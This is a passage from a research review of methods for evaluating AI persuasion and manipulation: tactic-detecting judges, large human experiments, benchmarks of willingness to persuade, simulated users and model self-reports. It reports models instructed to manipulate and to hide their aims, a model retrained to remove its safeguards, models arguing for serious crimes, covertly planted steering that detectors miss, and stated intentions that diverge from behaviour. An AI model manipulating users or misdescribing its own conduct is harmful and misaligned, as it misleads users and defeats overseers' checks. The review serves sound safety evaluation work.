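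Experts then labelled a few of these difficult replies. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and their agreement with lay labellers was −0.05. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge identifies the tactics more reliably than laypeople do. But 0.15 is very low, and perhaps neither the judge nor the human labellers can identify them reliably in borderline cases.

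### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues tested one AI model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They ran three experiments in each country, on public policy, personal finance and health. A third of the participants talked to a model instructed to win them over to one side using manipulative tactics (the instructed condition). Another third talked to a model that had a side to argue for but no instruction to use these tactics (the uninstructed condition). The rest read one-sided flip cards.

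| Domain | Belief | In-principle commitment | Monetary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, from 0 to 100 | Signing a petition | Giving part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary sum between two funds | Asking to see a financial adviser | Staking an extra bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Preference between two supplements | Asking to see a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

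The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only afterwards.

The researchers scored belief change as yes or no. People who started on the other side had to cross the midpoint (a "flip"), and everyone else had to move at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale (a "strengthened belief"). These thresholds discard a lot of information, since someone who moves from 10 to 49 counts as unmoved.

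The judge scored tactics only in the public policy conversations, because the researchers had validated it only there. The percentages of people in this table come from the study's published counts.

| Public policy | Instructed | Uninstructed | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not scored |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
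| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The instruction more than tripled the share of replies with a tactic, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Both AI conditions did better than the cards on every outcome except donations, where the difference could be due to chance.

The 8.8% may be too high. Judging from its accuracy on the clear examples, the judge caught about 94% of replies with a tactic and wrongly flagged about 4.6% of those without. If it made mistakes at the same rates in the experiment, the true share in the uninstructed condition was about 4.7%, and half of the flagged replies were false alarms. The same correction barely changes the figure for the instructed condition (about 29%), so tactics may actually have been six times as common there, which makes the similar outcomes more striking.

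Still, the experiment doesn't rule out some effect from the tactics. The 95% interval for the difference in petition signing between the two AI conditions runs from about −2.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The uninstructed model raised signing by about 5 points compared with the cards, so the extra tactics could have had no effect or roughly doubled that increase.

In the other two domains, the instruction had some effect on belief. In health, 55% of people flipped in the instructed condition and 41% in the uninstructed one. Beliefs also strengthened more often in the instructed condition in both health (59% against 50%) and finance (49% against 42%). All three differences were significant, but none of the differences in behaviour were. If the instruction also increased tactics in these domains, a count of tactics would have ranked the two conditions correctly for belief. It isn't known whether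 it did, because the judge scored tactics only in the third domain. The finding that propensity doesn't predict efficacy therefore comes from one model and two conditions in that domain.

The persuasiveness of the cards complicates comparisons between domains. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Relative to the cards, the instructed model multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief by 4.8 in finance and by 1.04 in health. But more people's beliefs strengthened after talking to the model in health than in finance, as a percentage of participants. The ratio was lower in health because beliefs also strengthened for 58% of people who saw the cards there, compared with only 17% in finance. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they presented their arguments as reviews by people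 who had tried the supplements.

The comparisons between countries have a related problem. They combined people who had talked to a model with people who had read cards, so they compared outcomes rather than persuasive effects. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 tests, but they may have been readier to sign or spend whatever they had just read. The researchers conclude that results from one country may not hold in another, which is probably right.

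### Tactics that went with less persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual tactics in the policy conversations. People whose chatbot had appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs and act in the way it promoted. People whose chatbot had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to change their beliefs. These results come from the latest version of the paper, which corrects a data-filtering error that affected the original results.

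This is weak evidence about what each tactic does. The researchers didn't adjust the significance tests for the number of comparisons. Eight tactics and four outcomes would make 32 tests, and one or two of those would look significant by chance. The true number of tests is somewhat lower, since they left out rare tactics. They also didn't assign the tactics at random. A model may use fear or guilt when a user is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the tactic and the lack of persuasion. To test whether appeals to guilt put people off, researchers would have to randomly assign some chatbots to use guilt.

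### Counting factual claims

A much simpler feature, the number of checkable claims, has done better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. These included instructions to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, and to appeal to the person's moral values. GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims. For a test sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

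Prompts that produced more claims also changed attitudes more. Each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of support on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38), so a prompt that adds ten claims should add about 3 points. The correlation across prompts was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so it is unclear how closely individual prompts follow this otherwise well-established slope.

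The researchers then extended the analysis to all their conditions, which also varied the model, its training and whether it had information about the user. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training. The researchers compared the claim count with a statistical model that could use every detail of the conditions, so the 44% is a share of the differences between conditions, not of the much larger differences between people.

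The slope also predicts very poorly in one comparison within the same study. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade best, and had the chatbot send that one. With Meta's open-weight Llama models, this added 1.15 claims per conversation, for which the slope predicts a gain of about 0.35 points. The measured gain was 2.32 points, nearly seven times as much. Either each claim was far more persuasive in those conversations, or the selection favoured something other than the number of claims. An evaluator who relied on the claim count would have greatly underestimated the gain.

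Counting claims doesn't show whether they are true. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25 when told to use information, but the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, Science version) concludes that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

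The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conditions where more of the claims were inaccurate were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make information up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator worried about manipulation needs to score accuracy separately, because a high claim count doesn't show whether the claims are true.

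### Why one count predicted and the other didn't

Part of the explanation is statistical. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared many combinations of prompt, model and training, with average claim counts ranging from a handful to more than 25. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics in only two conditions, and a comparison of two conditions could miss even a feature with a moderate influence on persuasion.

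Claims are also easier to count than tactics. Fact-checkers and GPT-4o largely agreed on the number of claims in a message, but experts and the judge hardly agreed on the difficult cases of manipulation. The extra noise in tactic counts would make a real relationship between tactics and persuasion look weaker than it is.

Adding up different tactics may also have hidden their effects. Suppose an instruction makes a model appeal to guilt more often, which reduces persuasion, and malign opponents more often, which increases it. The total number of tactics would rise, but the average effect could stay the same. The correlations for individual tactics fit this pattern, though they are weak evidence. Counting claims is less prone to this problem because most claims in these conversations support the same conclusion.

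Facts may also persuade people better than pressure does, which would fit the results of *Just the Facts*. The model could use facts in both of Google DeepMind's AI conditions, which may be why the two were equally persuasive, with the manipulative tactics adding little. Nobody has reported how many claims the model made in each condition. If the instructed model replaced some of its facts with threats and guilt, those tactics could have worked without raising the total effect. Counting the claims in the existing transcripts would be an easy way to check.

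The evidence supporting the claim count concerns attitudes. In the petition experiments, the prompt that emphasised information did not have the same advantage in getting people to sign, so the claim count is not a general measure of persuasiveness.

### Willingness to persuade

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, the benchmark by Kowal and colleagues, tests whether a model will argue for something when told to. Like some other output measures, it isn't meant to predict efficacy. It has 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions to incitement to serious crimes. The model under test talks to a simulated user who starts out disagreeing. After each reply, one model judges whether the tested model tried to persuade, and another checks for refusals.

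In the original 2025 tests, every model argued for the harmless statements every time, but the models differed greatly on the harmful ones. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) updated the results. On topics such as mass murder and human trafficking, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had attempted persuasion in 35% of cases.

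These rates depend on the prompt and on how much the model reasons. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the prompt, one of which presented the exercise as research, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the harmful topics was 75%. It was about 90% when the model reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length. The other two models stayed near zero at either level of reasoning. Evaluators should therefore report the prompt and reasoning setting with the score, and test the settings users will get.

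Willingness matters even if it doesn't measure efficacy, because the number of people changed depends on both. Willingness can also vary far more between models than efficacy does. In one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the persuasive effects of four leading models, all told to persuade, ranged from 8.6 to 11.8 points, so the most effective would change about 1.4 times as many minds as the least effective. A model that agrees to argue for a crime 90% of the time makes 90 times as many attempts as one that agrees 1% of the time. The effects on political opinions may not carry over to extreme topics, but efficacy would have to vary far more there to matter as much as willingness.

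Scoring what the model writes is also the only option for the most harmful topics. It lets researchers test whether a chatbot would try to talk someone into murder, when measuring how many people it could persuade would be unethical.

However, low willingness depends on the model's safeguards. In the original study, Kowal and colleagues used OpenAI's customisation service to retrain GPT-4o and remove its safeguards. Its refusal rates on the harmful topics fell from 10–40% to 0–3%. A company that lets customers retrain its model should test the retrained version too.

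Researchers disagree about whether Gemini 3 Pro is more effective at manipulation as well as more willing to attempt it. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's safety report found that the model manipulated more readily than earlier ones, but found no evidence that it did so more effectively. They object that the odds of flipping someone's opinion had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the experiment had too few participants to rule out chance. They think the model had most likely become more effective. They are right that the report doesn't show that efficacy stayed the same, but such an imprecise estimate is also weak evidence that it rose.

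### Influence that a judge can't see

A judge can label a tactic only if it shows in the text. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well detectors find "hidden intentions", their term for covert patterns in a model's replies that steer users. Their ten categories include undisclosed advertising, political slant, invented consensus and emotional manipulation. Others, such as insecure code and excessive caution, have less to do with persuasion. The researchers use "intention" loosely, to include patterns that training produced by accident.

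Researchers set up two small open-weight models to show each manipulative pattern only when a particular topic came up, so that they knew which replies contained it. They trained simple classifiers to detect the pattern, but the classifiers did badly when it appeared with a different topic. For several categories, the classifiers scored below 0.15 on F1, a measure that is 1 if a detector catches every case without a false alarm. They also flagged harmless replies that shared vocabulary with the manipulative ones, which suggests they had learned the topic and style instead of the manipulation.

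Language models acting as judges can take more of the context into account. But Srivastav and colleagues report that these judges, too, became unreliable outside controlled conditions, and that using larger models or ones that reason before answering did not solve the problem. The test was relatively easy, because every manipulation was overt and fitted into a single reply.

Rare manipulation is especially hard to find. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's million replies are manipulative, and that a judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 manipulative replies and 9,990 others, so only about one in twelve flagged replies is manipulative. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise this to nearly half. A judge that seems excellent on a balanced test set, where half the examples are manipulative, may therefore be of little use for searching a company's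 logs.

Some influence doesn't show in any single reply. If a travel chatbot recommends a sponsor's hotel, the recommendation may be sensible for that user. The bias appears only when it recommends the same hotel to thousands of people with different needs. To test for this, an evaluator must first suspect that the hotel recommendations are biased. They could then send the chatbot many requests that differ only in which hotel is the sponsor, and check whether its recommendations change with the sponsor.

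## Replacing human participants with simulated users

Scoring a chatbot's replies leaves open how anyone would respond to them. An evaluator who wants an answer without recruiting people can have a second language model play the user, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did with their simulated reader. A fuller version has five steps:

1. Write a short profile of a person, or copy one from a real survey participant.
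2. Tell a language model to answer as that person, and ask for an opinion from 0 to 100.
3. Have the chatbot talk to this simulated user for several turns.
4. Ask for the opinion again, or offer the simulated user something to buy, sign or give to.
5. Repeat with hundreds of profiles, and with a control conversation for comparison.

Simulating users is fast and cheap, and it exposes nobody to harmful persuasion. Researchers can test whether a chatbot talks a simulated patient out of taking their medicine, which they couldn't do with real patients. The results are useful only if simulated users respond roughly as people would, and several studies have tested whether they do.

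### Simulated participants who changed too much

In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) gave about 1,200 American adults either a text or a short chat that encouraged them to live more sustainably. They put two equally large groups of simulated participants through the same procedure. One group had profiles copied from the real participants, and a program assembled the other group's profiles from lists of names, jobs and hobbies.

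All participants, real and simulated, answered questions about sustainable consumption before and after receiving a persuasive message. On a scale with a maximum of 1, scores rose by 0.017 for real participants, 0.139 for simulated participants with real profiles and 0.246 for those with invented profiles. The simulations therefore exaggerated the change by factors of about 8 and 15. Because no group went without a persuasive message, these changes can't be read as persuasive effects, but they can still be compared across the three groups.

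Doudkin and colleagues also asked participants how much single-use plastic they used, which couldn't have changed during a five-round chat. Real people's answers hardly moved (0.0005 in one of the chat conditions), but the two simulated groups' answers shifted by about 0.21 and 0.17. The researchers suspect a bias towards socially desirable answers.

### Who changes their mind after one argument

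On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of these replies for *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

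Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. GPT-5.5 therefore agreed with the posters on 58.9% of the replies, and GPT-4o-mini on about 54%.

The models also erred in different directions. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of the replies persuasive, and GLM-4.7 about a third. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, it judged only about 20% persuasive. An evaluator could therefore make the same arguments look very persuasive or very weak by rewording the simulator's instructions.

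This was a hard test because the models had no information about the posters beyond what the posters had written, and some of the "unsuccessful" replies may have changed someone's mind later in the discussion. Evaluators also usually need only the average effect, and errors about individuals can cancel out. But Lin Chen and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another much more than with people, so averaging over several models would not remove their shared errors.

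Some of those shared errors concern what makes an argument persuasive. People were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's, while the models favoured replies with similar vocabulary. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of simulated ones, on average. That gap is uncertain because only about 1% of the replies were purely emotional. If it is real, tests with these simulators would underestimate how persuasive a chatbot is when it appeals to emotion.

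### Simulated customers and real purchases

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these customers, 793 paid. At several points in 374 of the conversations, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

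| Customers and stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers: about to decide | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator replaced much of the non-buyers' resistance with interest, though it didn't invent purchases. For example, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?". On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, the simulator's messages were 0.40 of a step too far towards deciding for non-buyers and 0.09 for buyers. No person checked the classifications, but a classifier from a different developer gave a similar gap.

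Liang Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The simulator's messages became only 0.10 of a step too keen for non-buyers, but 0.19 of a step too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction merely moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is doubtful, because a perfect simulator would show the same pattern. Suppose half of real customers respond to a certain sales message by writing "Busy" and leaving, while the other half ask the price and later buy. A perfect simulator has no information about who will buy, so it would write "Busy" half the time for both groups. Its replies would seem too keen compared with those of the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with those of the buyers. The instruction may therefore have solved most of the problem.

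This objection doesn't explain why the original simulator overstated customers' interest for both groups, or why the gap varied with the agent's sales tactic. When the agent had just pitched the service, 45% of real messages showed a customer considering it, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were almost the same (3.5% and 4.7%). An evaluator who used this simulator to compare a pushy chatbot with a patient one would probably overrate the pushy one.

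### Wrong size, right order?

A simulator, like intention questions, could exaggerate every effect and still rank chatbots correctly, which is enough for a company that only wants to choose the least persuasive version. The evidence on whether simulators rank chatbots correctly is mixed.

Before their main study, Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated participants to choose the best four of seven persuasion strategies. All four had little effect on real people. Across the four, the correlations between simulated and real results after the intervention were mostly negative, for example −0.91 for support for climate policies. But with only four conditions, the Fisher interval for that correlation runs from almost −1 to 0.40, and the strategies had such similar effects on people that there was hardly any ranking for the simulation to predict.

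The most favourable evidence concerns news headlines. The website Upworthy used to randomly show visitors different headlines for the same article and count the clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested whether models could pick the headline with the higher click rate in 2,892 pairs whose rates clearly differed, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

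- A small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, was right 53.7% of the time.
- Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time, slightly less often than a simple statistical classifier trained on earlier tests.
- The same Qwen model, after training on clicks from earlier tests, was right 86.5% of the time.

Models can therefore learn to rank messages by their effect on behaviour, and training on what people did helped far more than using a larger model. However, Jung and An had thousands of earlier experiments to train on, which an evaluator of persuasive chatbots is unlikely to have. Clicking on a headline is also very different from changing one's mind in a conversation.

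Jung and An also cite two studies in which simulated users matched the direction of the effect in past online experiments 70% to 80% of the time. In another study they cite, a model's raw predictions recovered only 39% of the Upworthy effect, so simulators don't always exaggerate effects.

The ranking of persuasive chatbots can depend on the simulator. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had five leading models argue with three kinds of simulated user. A sixth "persuader" only repeated in every message that the claim was true, or that it was false. It ranked second of six when the simulated user was an ordinary language model, and first when that model also received a map of how the user's beliefs were connected.

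Repetition came last with the third kind of simulated user. This simulator breaks each message into separate claims, uses them to update the probabilities of several connected beliefs by a fixed rule, and only then has a language model write the reply. Its ranking is more plausible, but Moore and colleagues did not test the six persuaders on people, so nobody knows whether the order of the other five is right.

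Models do better at estimating average change when they can read a real person's side of the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conditions the model had a hidden aim. Four models then read each conversation and the person's first belief rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, and their average errors were small, between −1.6 and +2.8 points on a 100-point scale.

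The predictions for individuals were poor. Their typical error was 20 to 22 points, while the real changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate. Some of the correlation may come from the first rating, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up. The method can replace a survey, but it still needs real conversations, so people are still exposed to the chatbot.

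### Calibrating a simulator on people

Calibration uses human experiments to estimate how simulated effects translate into real ones. The evaluator runs the same conditions, including a control, on people and on simulated users. The evaluator then uses some of the conditions to fit a line relating simulated effects to human ones, and tests the line on the rest.

Suppose that simulated effects of 10, 20 and 30 points correspond to effects of 3, 5 and 7 points on people. The line through these results is

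predicted human effect = 1 + 0.2 × simulated effect

A new chatbot with a simulated effect of 25 points should therefore move people by about 6 points. The evaluator can check how reliable that figure is by predicting the human effects in the held-out conditions and measuring the errors. With 500 people per group, the human effects in the earlier tax example had a standard error of about 1.1 points, so prediction errors of that size aren't evidence against the simulator. If the predictions are no more accurate than assigning every condition the average human effect, the simulator hasn't improved them. If the company wants to compare models, it should hold out whole models.

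Each outcome needs its own correction from simulated to real participants. In the sustainability study, multiplying the change in consumption among simulated participants with real profiles by 0.12 gives the change among real people. Applying the same factor to plastic use gives a shift of about 0.025, but real people's answers hardly changed.

Simulated users also have to be calibrated against effects measured in experiments. Checking whether their answers resemble real ones doesn't require an experiment, but it doesn't show whether the estimated effects are accurate. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested three small models against an experiment on climate messages with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Showing the models answers from similar real people brought their simulated answers closest to the real ones, but made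 the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on people's actions rose from 8 to 44 points.

A simulator can predict individuals very accurately and still misestimate a chatbot's persuasive effect. Suppose that 40% of people sign a petition after talking to a chatbot and 30% of the control group do. If the simulator's only mistake is to predict that another 3% of the chatbot group will sign, it will estimate an effect of 13 percentage points instead of 10. According to Liang Chen, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that correlated errors can bias an estimate by about 30% even when predictions are 90% accurate.

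An evaluator with many real conversations but few survey answers can use a different correction. Suppose a model reads 10,000 conversations and predicts an average change of 9 points. The evaluator surveys a random 500 of those users before and after their conversations, and finds that the model's predictions for them are 4 points too high on average. Subtracting this error gives an estimate of 5 points, which is unbiased however inaccurate the model is. But the predictions reduce the number of people to survey only modestly, by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predicted and real changes. At r = 0.46, the best result Shen and colleagues report, surveying about 790 people could give the same precision as surveying 1,000 without the predictions. The evaluator still needs a control group to estimate the persuasive effect.

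### Signs that a simulator can't be trusted

Anyone can repeat the test with the "persuader" that only restates its claim, and a simulator that finds it as convincing as real arguments has failed. A few other checks need no new human participants:

- Argue for and against the same claim, starting equally far from full agreement with the persuader. In one of Moore and colleagues' tests, arguments for letting felons vote moved a simulated user by 92 points, and arguments against moved it by none. Real people may also be easier to move in one direction, but a gap this large is a warning.
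- Replace the model that plays the user, or reword its instructions. If the order of the chatbots changes, at least one of the rankings is wrong.
- Compare beliefs with actions. In Li and Ji's human data, the correlation between climate belief and action was 0.11, but in the simulations it ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 depending on the prompt. Such a simulator could easily miss the gap between attitudes and signing that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

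A simulator that passes validation can stop working once a developer trains a chatbot against it, as can any measure that becomes a target. Calibration is also hardest for the topics where simulation is most attractive. An evaluator can compare simulated and real effects for petitions and savings plans, but not for advice to stop taking heart medication. Applying the same correction to medication advice assumes that the simulator exaggerates or understates effects to the same degree in both cases, and no ethical experiment can check that directly.

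## Asking the model about its own intentions

An evaluator can also ask the model whether it tries to persuade people. This takes little effort, but the answers are useful only if they match the model's behaviour, and in most tests so far they have matched it poorly.

### Four kinds of model self-report

Researchers use "self-report" for four different things:

- A questionnaire answer describes a general tendency. The model rates its agreement with "I tend to press people to change their minds" at 2 out of 5.
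- A forecast predicts behaviour in a given situation. The evaluator describes users who are unsure about taking out a loan, and the model answers that it would urge 5% of them to take it.
- A stated aim is an answer given during a conversation. A user asks the chatbot whether it is trying to sell her a supplement, and it replies that it only wants to help.
- Written reasoning is text that some models produce before replying. It might include a plan to mention the user's children because he seems worried about them.

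An evaluator can collect questionnaire answers and forecasts before anyone uses the chatbot, but can collect stated aims and written reasoning only once a conversation has started.

### From a statement to a changed mind

None of these is direct evidence about users. A model's statement can predict persuasive effect only if the statement matches the model's behaviour and that behaviour matches how much users change. In this invented example, each chatbot has 100,000 conversations.

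| Chatbot | Says it tries to persuade in | Tries to persuade in | Effect per attempt | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% of conversations | 20% | 5 points | 1,000 |
| B | 2% of conversations | 20% | 5 points | 1,000 |
| C | 20% of conversations | 20% | 0 points | 0 |

Model B changes as many people's minds as model A, but its answer suggests a tenth as many attempts to persuade, so an evaluator who relied on the answers would wrongly clear it. The same evaluator would worry unnecessarily about model C, because its answer is as accurate as A's but its attempts don't work.

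A model's statements can also be weakly correlated with its effect on users even when both are moderately correlated with its behaviour. If the statements are related to the effect only through behaviour, and the relationships are linear, the two correlations multiply. A correlation of 0.4 between statements and behaviour and one of 0.5 between behaviour and effect would give 0.2 between statements and effect.

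A company's own instructions can make a model's stated intentions differ from its behaviour. In the petition experiments, for example, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to hide their aim, so a participant who asked about it would presumably have received a misleading answer.

### What questionnaires predict

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 chat models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour. The models took a self-control questionnaire and the Big Five, a standard personality test that scores people on five traits, including agreeableness. In one task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers counted a switch to the user's answer as sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were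 in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, and tested whether the questionnaire and the sycophancy task could reveal which models had it. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had the persona by more than 35. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. The persona greatly changed how the models described themselves but hardly changed how often they gave in to users. If a company tells its chatbot to be "respectful and never pushy", the chatbot might similarly give reassuring answers to a questionnaire while being as pushy as before.

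In a related experiment on persuasion itself, *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) used activation steering to make Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, more "evil" or more sycophantic. Neither change significantly affected how often the model, without being told to, tried to persuade a user in its first reply. The experiment did not collect self-reports, but it is another case in which changing a model's apparent character had little effect on the behaviour an evaluator would care about.

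One objection to the Big Five results is that they rely on a link found in people. An agreeable person may tend to give in to others, but a model could truthfully describe itself as agreeable and still stick to its answers. Two larger studies therefore asked about things chatbots do.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire items into statements about the advice a chatbot gives, then wrote 2,262 dilemmas to test them. In one, a user has five minutes to book a holiday in a flash sale but hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. xAI's Grok 4 advised booking, while all the human raters preferred waiting. To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only dilemmas that divided the raters. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive option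 more than half the time.

That contrast is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to half of a set of dilemmas. If the researchers had written dilemmas in which acting quickly was more sensible, the same models would have looked more impulsive. Self-reports also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others. This is stronger evidence, because the dilemmas were worded the same way for every model.

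For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, in a fresh conversation each time. The answers were very consistent and grouped into five traits. Contreras then had 151 people use the same five traits to rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

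The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because even with that noise the correlations could have reached 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. People were most consistent in rating how guarded a model was, but on that trait the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, and people rated it slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

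The results also depended on the format of the questions. Contreras asked about the same tendencies both directly and through short scenarios with four possible responses. The two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models (the average correlation was −0.07), so an evaluator could change which model appears most cautious by changing the format.

### When another model checks the answers

Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. For responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The length and formatting of replies did not explain the agreement with the judges.

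An evaluator who had used only language models as judges would have concluded that the questionnaire measured responsiveness fairly well. One possible explanation is that models share an idea of a good assistant, which shapes both how they describe themselves and how they rate one another. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.04, and with five traits to compare, at least one difference that large would appear by chance almost one time in five. Still, evaluators can easily guard against this possible bias by checking self-reports of manipulation against replies that people have labelled.

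### Asking in the same conversation

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results, in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about the exact behaviour they were going to test. Before a card game, for example, they asked each model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in that game, instead of whether it was generally cautious. They tested each model under 54 combinations of settings, such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness, and calculated how well its answers predicted its behaviour across them. The table shows the average correlations.

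| Behaviour | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one type of conversation and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, specific questions predicted the first three behaviours, while the Big Five predicted none of them. Stronger stated intentions to avoid bias were associated with more stereotyped answers. In separate conversations, the specific questions still predicted honesty but no longer predicted sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive relationship overall between self-reports and behaviour. Personas made self-reports more consistent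 but didn't restore the relationship for any of the other nine.

The last column helps explain the collapse. A model became sycophantic under different settings depending on whether it had first answered a questionnaire. Its answers stay in the text it processes, so they can act like a prompt, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt an approach after being asked to evaluate it. A question about pressuring users might likewise change how much the model pressures them. An evaluator who wants to predict behaviour in ordinary use should therefore ask the questions in one conversation and test the behaviour in another.

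Differences in sycophancy between settings did not carry over from one conversation to another, so a questionnaire had no stable tendency to predict. The collapse therefore doesn't show that models misdescribe such a tendency. Whether self-reports can identify the more sycophantic of two models is a separate question.

That distinction also explains why these results differ from the near-zero correlations in the larger studies. Kocielnik and colleagues compared settings of the same model, while Taubenfeld and colleagues and Contreras compared different models. Asking specific questions helps, but it did not make self-reports track differences in behaviour between models. Asking the question in the same conversation as the behavioural test also helps, though partly because the question changes the behaviour.

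None of these studies tested persuasion. Persuasion probably resembles sycophancy more than implicit bias, because it can depend heavily on the prompt, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in Kowal and colleagues' benchmark. If so, a questionnaire completed before release would poorly predict what the model does once customers write their own prompts.

### Asking for a forecast

A forecast is easier to check than a personality rating because evaluators can compare the predicted number with a count of the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models from six developers to forecast their own behaviour in nine tests, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse. In the sycophancy test, each model forecast how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of several academic subjects when a user disagreed. The researchers measured how well the forecasts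 identified the situations in which the behaviour was most common.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast for itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
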